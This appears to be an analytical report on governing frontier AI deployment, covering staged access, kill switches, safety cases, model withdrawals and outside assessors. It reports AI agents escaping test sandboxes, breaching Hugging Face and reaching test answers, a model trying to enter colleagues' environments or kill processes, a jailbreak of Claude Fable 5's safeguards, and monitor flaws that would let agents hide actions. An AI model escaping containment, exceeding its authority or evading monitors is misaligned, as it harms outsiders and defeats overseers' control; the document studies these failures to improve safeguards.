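The replay is encouraging but limited evidence that the new safeguards work. OpenAI gave no figures for how many actions the safeguards caught. In one case they missed, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop in its environment. Both attempts failed, which is partly why they did little harm.

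### A breach during testing

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the following day. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the database they broke into held answers to the test they were taking.

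Good capability tests create this danger because testers try to bring out the most a model can do. The model is also at its least restrained during these tests, and only the containment of the test environment protects outsiders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed during a test flight and landed on people who were not passengers.

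OpenAI needed better isolation before the evaluation began. Skipping the evaluation would not have made OpenAI safer, because customers or criminals might then have discovered the ability after release. Testing is the first stage of exposure for a model that may have dangerous capabilities, so it needs its own conditions that must be met before it starts.

These two cases may be part of a larger problem. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The attorney general's claim is an allegation, and the 80 incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

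Neither case involved theft or a malicious employee, so the two cases confirm only the part of METR's argument about autonomous action. Transformer adds that staff who run evaluations often work with model versions without guardrails, which a malicious insider could misuse. Developers also use internal models to write code and monitor new models. A misaligned internal model could covertly alter the results of experiments, including those the developer uses to decide whether the next model is safe.

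### Conditions for each stage

Under the scheme OpenAI published in November 2026, researchers first train and test a model in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. Later, when the model needs access to more systems to be useful, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls built into the product.

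Dividing outside access further is useful because a developer can choose vetted users but not the public, and cannot control weights at all once they are published. The table lists reasonable conditions for five stages. The first two rows draw heavily on OpenAI's practice, and the others apply the same reasoning to wider access.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limit on exposure | Monitoring | Reason to stop | Who can stop it |
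|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated training and testing | Strong models have tried to escape and failed; the weights are secure | No live internet; minimal permissions | All runs that use tools | Any contact with the internet, or an alert that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes | The monitor automatically, or staff on call |
| Internal use | Tests of capability and of behaviour on long tasks; replays of past incidents | Few staff; limited data, spending and permissions | Whole tasks as well as single actions | An attempt to evade a control or exceed the model's authority | The monitor, the user, or the safety team |
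| Vetted users | Capability tests without refusals; checks on each user's identity and purpose | Named organisations and agreed uses | Each organisation's accounts, including signs that someone has stolen one | Use outside the agreement, or a new dangerous capability | The safety team |
| Public service | Attacks on the complete product by patient testers; a rehearsed withdrawal | Quotas, blocked uses and limited tools | Abuse detection across accounts | A bypass that gives serious new help to attackers | The incident team, or a government with legal power |
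| Open weights | Acceptable risk even after others remove the safeguards and improve the model | None after publication | Public reports only | None that the developer can enforce | Nobody |

A model that may reach OpenAI's Critical threshold needs strong safeguards from the first stage, because the company's framework requires them during development. At every stage, the person who can stop the model should not need permission from the team whose work this would interrupt.

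A clean record at one stage is not enough to justify moving to the next. Suppose a model has completed n sessions without causing a particular harm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n. If the developer allows m more sessions before it reviews the evidence again, the number of harmful events it should expect at that rate is:

3m/n

If the next stage is ten times as large as the last, this comes to 30 events. A developer could accept 30 awkward answers, and perhaps 30 small mistakes that staff can reverse. If the event is a catastrophe, the developer might want the expected number to stay below 0.01, so m can be no more than n/300. After 30,000 clean sessions, the developer could allow only 100 more in the next stage.

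Nobody could widen access to a product at that pace. A developer therefore has to justify widening access with other evidence about catastrophic risk, such as a test showing that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, or a barrier that keeps it away from anything it could use to do so. The developer can still learn about lesser faults from the sessions.

### Keeping training isolated

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems. According to OpenAI, frontier models now train with no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what each model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, reach the internet, or contact agents that are supposed to be isolated from them.

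These attempts are better evidence than a review of the design, because the attackers have abilities similar to those of the models inside. But as with any failed attack, a later model may find a way out that the current ones cannot, so OpenAI would have to repeat the attempts as its models improve.

A model isolated from the live internet during training may behave differently when it first gets access, and the developer will have less evidence about that behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the stricter security also caused significant costs and delays. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its security, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

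### Stopping a model in time

A stop rule works only if developers can notice a problem, decide what to do and halt the model before it can do irreversible harm. OpenAI's incidents show how each of these steps can fail.

Under a rule OpenAI had adopted by August, according to Help Net Security, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

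Business Today described a replay of the Hugging Face breach in which the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape. With another 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to carry out the stop, OpenAI could have halted the agents more than a day before the break-in.

The model that posted on GitHub needed an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, but publishing something takes only moments. If a model posted stolen data as soon as it got out, an alert 30 minutes after the escape would come too late to prevent the leak. The monitor would have to react while the model was still looking for a way out.

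OpenAI had a chance to apply its rule on 20 September, when a model in training got onto the internet and reached an outside chatbot. Someone was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, as it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

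Detection had worked well. The problem was in deciding whether to stop the run, because staff who expected an automatic stop could assume that without one the run was allowed to continue. The 11-day stop that followed was OpenAI's second such pause in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

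In November, OpenAI announced its 35-second control, called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starting a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room. If the job involves an agent, it must also have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
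3. That software checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for it.

The 35 seconds arise because the software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid checking every request afresh. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because research programs change often and many teams write them. With the control there, a faulty or compromised research program cannot ignore the order to stop.

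Control Room covers research. According to Raj, OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models that the public uses.

Control Room would not have settled September's confusion over whether to stop the run. A more important change may be that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internet contact is a good trigger because no model at that stage should have any.

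CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out other limits. A stopped job can no longer get output from a model, but the research program around it may keep running, so a harmful program that the model had already started might continue unless another control ended it. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped jobs and how many alarms were false. Staff who see many false alarms may start to distrust the system, so these figures would help outsiders judge whether it will work in an emergency.

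### Internal use

OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure, which IT之家 notes raises the risks. At this stage, OpenAI watches especially for attempts to get around security restrictions and for sensitive information going where it should not.

The developer can no longer rely mainly on isolation, because a model needs access to the company's code to help write it. The developer can still limit the model's access to what each task requires. An agent repairing one program, for example, does not need permission to change the backups or contact people outside the company. The developer can also require a person to approve actions that cannot be undone, such as publishing a file or deleting a database.

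The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a task and ask the user to review it. If the user thinks the alarm is false, the task continues. This works for most alarms because the user knows what the task is for. But the user also wants the work finished, and may not understand how a long series of actions fits together. When an alarm concerns an attempt to evade a control, somebody outside the project should decide whether the task continues.

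Internal use provides much better evidence about an agent's ordinary mistakes than a test does, because staff give the agent real work and can describe what went wrong, and the developer has complete records. It provides little evidence about misuse, so the developer still has to test for that separately before giving anyone else access.

### A release to selected users

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It did much the same with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that only a few trusted partners in its Project Glasswing programme received that model at launch, to use in defending computer systems.

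A restricted release suits cyber capabilities because the same skills help both attackers and defenders. A company that maintains widely used software can use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar tool. Anthropic gave these partners a version with fewer safeguards because the full set would have blocked some of their legitimate work.

The main protection is the choice of users, so the developer has to check who they are, agree with them on what they may do, and keep anyone else out of their accounts. The terms should let the developer cut off access without notice. The partners' good conduct is weak evidence that a public launch would be safe, because Anthropic picked them for being trustworthy. Anthropic can learn from them what the model does on real networks and how often its safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

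On 9 June, Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so the public launch depended on Fable's stronger safeguards. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a wider safety margin than at any earlier launch. Someone who found a small gap in the classifiers would most likely get help only with routine tasks inside that margin.

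### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and why

Three days later, Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone. Anthropic had suspended both models after the US government ordered it to deny them to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality.

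The order cited national security but gave no details. It followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) says that the Department of Commerce later lifted the controls and that the model returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

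Anthropic argued that the danger was small. It found that every older model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that several could identify the same flaws. Before the launch, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also mistakenly flags harmless programming requests more often.

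Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its model back. Anthropic says researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If its comparison with weaker models is right, the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do.

The government's caution is still understandable. On 12 June, it had a report of a bypass in one of the world's most capable models, which had been public for three days, and it could not easily tell whether the bypass would work for more harmful requests. OpenAI's rule for its own serious alerts is also to stop access until the facts are clear. But the order was based on users' nationality, which had little to do with how dangerous the bypass was, since an American criminal could have used it just as well.

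Anthropic objects that nobody could release a frontier model if every narrow jailbreak led to a withdrawal, since no model resists them all. This is a fair objection to a rule that treats all jailbreaks alike. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has started to draft a scale based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what people can do with existing tools?
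- For how many kinds of harmful task does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Based on the evidence Anthropic gives, the Amazon method would score low on the first question. A jailbreak that let a novice get reliable help with a pathogen would score high on it. That would justify immediate withdrawal even if the jailbreak scored low on discoverability and only one person had found it, because one capable attacker may be enough. The developer should therefore not just average the four scores.

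The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a model worldwide at very short notice if it runs the model on computers it controls or through cooperating partners. It cannot show that withdrawal would come in time to prevent a catastrophe.

### Planning a withdrawal

Anthropic's only immediate way to obey an order about some users was to cut off all of them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, recommend that developers prepare a range of narrower responses before they need them:

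- blocking particular users, or allowing only approved ones;
- limiting how many requests people can make or how many outputs a model can produce;
- filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can process at once, or removing a feature;
- forbidding certain uses, or cutting off tools such as a web browser;
- shutting the model down.

The right safeguard depends on the threat. A limit on requests slows a spam campaign but does little against someone who needs only a few answers about a pathogen. A filter for dangerous biological designs may help more in that case, unless the attacker has found a way past it.

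O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-part process from cybersecurity. First, the developer works out what could go wrong, decides what will trigger each response, and names the people who can order it. Second, it monitors the model and passes serious warnings to those people. Third, when they order a correction, staff carry it out, tell customers and the authorities, and move essential users to another system. Finally, the developer repairs the fault, tests the repair, and looks for the cause before restoring access.

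Some triggers should be automatic because an agent can do harm before a committee can meet. Others need a person's judgement because nobody can list every danger in advance. September's confusion suggests that the plan should also include a default for staff to follow when an automatic stop fails. For a serious alert, the safe default is to stop the run by hand at once.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a small commercial change widens exposure. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of requests customers can make each hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now work continuously, and people start using them for political destabilisation and trade secret theft. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. The model had not changed, so a developer that reviewed only new models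 would have missed the risk. Higher quotas, new tools and greater autonomy should go through the same review as giving a new group of users access.

Withdrawal gets harder as more people depend on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either was built into many other products. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when it disappeared, yet Steptoe's *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order* cited the case to warn firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. If a hospital or a power company has built its work around a model, shutting the model down could itself kill people. Developers can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what they may withdraw, keeping an older and safer model ready, and asking customers that run essential services to practise switching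 to it.

Companies also lose money and customers when they withdraw a model, and may fall behind competitors that take fewer precautions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that pausing training hurt it competitively, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company can resist this pressure more easily if it writes a stop rule before launch than if it decides at the time.

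### Publishing the weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their plan because the restrictions they propose would be largely unenforceable for these models. As with stolen weights, the developer cannot find or erase copies that people have downloaded and passed on. It also cannot block users, lower their quotas or add filters once they stop sending requests to its service.

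The developer may hear about a new kind of misuse from researchers, journalists or the police, but it has no conversations to search or accounts to close. If it publishes a corrected version, people who want the old behaviour can keep using the old one.

Running a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights can still be useful. The developer can find common faults, see what people want from the model, and decide against publication if it discovers a dangerous ability. But a good record for the service's safeguards does not show that the published model will be safe, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. The relevant test measures what the model can do after skilled people have tried to remove its safeguards and improve it at the harmful task. The developer also has to leave a wider margin for later improvement than it would for a hosted model, because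 it cannot respond when somebody finds a better method.

Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and free users from depending, as Fable's users did, on a company or government that might cut them off. If equally capable weights are already available, one more set may add little to the risk. A developer can reasonably publish a model's weights when tests show that even a modified version would not give an attacker serious new help.

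Publication can also weaken the safeguards of other models. In another imaginary case from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and attackers use it to devise prompts that defeat a more capable model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers, but attackers could use the leaked model to hack into their accounts. The developer therefore withdraws its own model from everyone, though it can do nothing about the leaked one.

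## Deciding whether to release, and who reviews the decision

By the time a developer is ready to launch a model, it has test scores, records of internal use, results of attacks on the model's safeguards, and a list of things it could not check. Someone has to decide whether this evidence is good enough to release the model. The people who know the evidence best usually work for the company that wants to sell the model, so it matters how they must justify the decision and who can overrule them.

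### What a safety case contains

A developer can set out its reasons for releasing a model in a structured argument called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case has to explain why test results justify the release, rather than just list them as a test report does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

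A safety case has four parts:

- The claim states what is safe, for which users and under what conditions. "This model is safe" is too vague to check.
- The argument divides the claim into smaller ones that together would establish it.
- The evidence supports each of the smaller claims.
- The stated doubts record how each claim could turn out to be false.

Stelling and colleagues list the arguments that AI developers usually make. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The evidence for these arguments comes from capability tests, attacks on the safeguards, and tests of behaviour, respectively. Good behaviour is little protection against misuse, because a well-behaved model may still help someone who lies about their purpose.

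### A short example

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron. It wants to offer Heron to the public on its own computers, both as a chatbot and as an agent that edits customers' files. Its main claim is that the release will cause fewer than 0.005 expected catastrophes over the next six months, equivalent to one a century. The safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence | Stated doubt |
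|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heron gives novices little help in making a pathogen | Tests | A version without refusals scored well below the threshold on laboratory questions | Better prompts might raise the score |
| 2. If Heron could help, its safeguards would stop people getting that help | Tests | Four experts attacked the complete product for 200 hours each and failed | An attacker may work for longer or have a better idea |
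| 3. When Heron exceeds its authority, customers can undo the damage | Use | Staff ran 30,000 sessions and reversed all nine harmful actions | Customers may give vaguer instructions than staff do |
| 4. Heron cannot delete customers' backups | Neither | Engineers designed the agent without that permission and inspected the settings | The software that enforces permissions may have a fault |
| 5. The company can withdraw Heron within an hour | Tests | Staff did so in two rehearsals | Neither rehearsal took place during a real emergency |
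| 6. Few people who could start a pandemic with Heron's help want to | Neither | Past attacks and expert opinion | A capable assistant could increase the number of people who are able to |
| 7. This list covers every serious danger | Neither | Outside experts reviewed it | They may have the same blind spots as the company |

Evidence from use supports only the claim about damage that customers can undo. The three claims that rest on neither tests nor use differ greatly in strength. Engineers can inspect the permissions in claim 4, but nobody can tell what a list of dangers omits just by reading it.

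For pathogens, the barrier described in either claim 1 or claim 2 can prevent a catastrophe if the other fails. Suppose the reviewers think there is a 10% chance that claim 1 is false and, if it is, a 20% chance that claim 2 is also false. The chance that both are false is then 2%. If the reviewers would expect 0.1 catastrophes in six months without either barrier, the expected number is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, which is within the limit.

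But the figure of 0.1 comes from claim 6, which is a judgement about people. If the right figure is 0.5, the expected number rises to 0.01, twice the limit, even though every test result is the same. Such numbers are guesses, but because the company has written them down, a reviewer can dispute a particular one.

A safety case should also include the conditions that would make it invalid. Heron's case would lapse if somebody published a way to bypass the model's safeguards, or if the company gave the model web access or trained it further. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records foreseeable conditions in which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

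Reviewers also have to ask who produced the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. If Heron had graded its own tests, claims 1 and 2 would need support from evidence Heron could not influence.

### Reviewers with a veto

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before each frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time.

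Suppose any one of three reviewers can veto a release, and each would notice a fatal flaw in half of all bad safety cases. If they judge independently, together they will veto 87.5% of the bad cases (1 − 0.5³). If they all rely on the same summary from the research team, the figure may be closer to 50%. But three independent reviewers who each wrongly reject one good case in ten would together block 27% of the good ones.

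OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of a run to be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives managers, who would otherwise gain mainly from speed, a reason to care about safety. It could also give them a reason to report fewer incidents, much as Wentworth's programmers stopped reporting errors. OpenAI's recommendation to keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity would make underreporting harder.

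The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. An approved safety case for an AI model therefore may not offer the assurance that one for a reactor would. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that the guidelines would be enough, but thought that a company that fully followed them would be far ahead of current practice.

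### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards for a release are adequate and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group's involvement is allowed but not required.

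The advisory group's power to recommend is weaker than the vetoes in the September guidelines. Managers who decide on a release also know that the company's income depends on releases. OpenAI's process nonetheless stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that decision normal and said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety concerns may both have been reasons to withhold the model. The process would face a harder test with a model that customers loved but that might help someone make a pathogen.

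The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by withholding its own and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

Stelling and colleagues object that if several companies judge their risks relative to one another's, they could all weaken their standards together. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each adds 10% to the existing risk, too little for anyone to measure. The total risk rises by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although each company can say it made no noticeable difference. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase would prevent this only if somebody could measure the overall risk.

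### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. In its view, if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would become less able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in July that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

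The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even users backed by a leading state would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It says this would probably require security close to RAND's Level 4, the second-highest on a five-level scale. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and outside review of its reports. Anthropic cannot promise to meet the recommendation unilaterally, but it has made further commitments that apply if it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standards.

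GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The company also added public Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals against which it will grade its own progress, and public Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*. They felt that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work, but conceded that people could easily have believed the company had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

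Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, since a pause by one company may do little good if an equally capable rival carries on. But people value a pledge mainly because it holds when keeping it is difficult, and competition is the most predictable source of difficulty. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit. It has used that kind of freedom. InfoCom reports that the company delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to security incidents. But the freedom to pause doesn't let outsiders predict when Anthropic will use it.

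The old pledge was also less firm than it looked, because Anthropic itself judged when a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. This is a useful check because a company that chooses its reviewers alone can avoid the harshest ones.

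### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Some critics think the whole approach of these policies is mistaken. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, but the views were their own.

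They mainly object that companies list and guard against the dangers they can foresee but never estimate the total risk, including from dangers they have missed. They want each company to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate, detect, or contain a dangerous capability, and then to state how much risk remains.

Small chances of failure at each step combine into a larger one. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. The developer has a 95% chance of having thought to look for it, a 95% chance of detecting it if it looked, and a 90% chance of containing it once detected. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%, so nearly one dangerous ability in five gets through. A framework that discusses only containment would give the impression that one in ten does.

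Collman and colleagues criticize Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which mentioned highly persuasive AI as a possible danger but left it out of the company's commitments because researchers did not understand it well enough. They argue that a risk assessment should record poor understanding of a danger as high uncertainty rather than leave the danger out. Anthropic could have justified the omission by showing that the chance of a catastrophe from persuasion was below a stated level.

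A company might object that any such number would be invented and that critics would attack it at once. Collman and colleagues reply that part of the reason to write down a guess is to let other people criticise it, so that the company can improve it. They cite NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. But engineers can test a spacecraft's parts separately, whereas nobody has an equivalent method for estimating how often a new model will help to start a pandemic.

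Collman and colleagues also argue that commercial pressure keeps companies from publishing risk estimates, because an honest estimate would frighten investors and legislators. Companies do have that incentive, but this doesn't prove it is why they publish no estimates. Collman and colleagues believe that anyone who builds a superintelligence with current knowledge will most likely cause a disaster. Readers who find that far too pessimistic can still ask companies for an estimate.

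Companies have replaced several of the criticised documents. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic says its Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. Neither change solves the problem of dangers nobody has listed, the subject of claim 7 in Heron's safety case.

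### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues reached a related conclusion by grading the twelve frameworks more systematically, on 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which supports the complaint about unlisted dangers.

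The low scores partly reflect the standard used, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so the youth of the science doesn't explain all of the low scores.

The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%. More than half the companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the rules, although appointing an auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

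Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, so a company could score higher or lower than its practices deserve. Anthropic's record shows why somebody should check those practices. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The delay probably mattered little. The weak elicitation was more serious, although Anthropic judged the risk of greatly underestimating the model's capabilities to be low. The public learned about both lapses only because the company disclosed them.

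### Testing by outsiders

Government institutes and private evaluators test many frontier models before release, usually at the developer's invitation. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests showed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

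Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe, and that OpenAI would have been free to ignore any objections from the institute's experts. It did not claim that the model was dangerous, but it concluded that no developer should have the final say on releasing such a model. A government with that power could also decide badly, as the June order that took Claude Fable 5 away from everyone suggests, but it would not earn money from the release.

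Outside testers are also short of time. In July 2026, some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting days to examine a model instead of the weeks they used to get. Several testing groups may share one connection to the model with a limit on requests, which they reach before they can do a thorough evaluation. Ten attempts at a simulated attack already leave a lot of uncertainty, and a tester with a tight limit may manage only two or three.

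Harder tests also cost more. A company asked EquiStamp, a testing firm, to build an exercise in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly, his firm would have to buy information about such flaws, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested that its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have involved the public in the test.

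Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks most of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may get less time with the next model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should start testing during training, because a misaligned model can do harm long before its public release.

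### The assessors OpenAI admitted

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman pledged to give outsiders "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each placed one researcher there to examine its monitoring of agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

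The pilot's outside reviewers found these weaknesses, which OpenAI's own staff had missed, in a system on which much of the company's safety depends. But the public may learn little from such reviews. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose what it had removed.

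On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Their terms, as Mowshowitz and WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe them, vary a good deal:

| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with confidential details removed |
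| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run? | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, with confidential details removed |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results and safety-case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | General lessons; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

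Apollo's assignment is close to a review of a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The evidence for the third claim comes from internal use, while the evidence for the others comes mainly from tests and training records.

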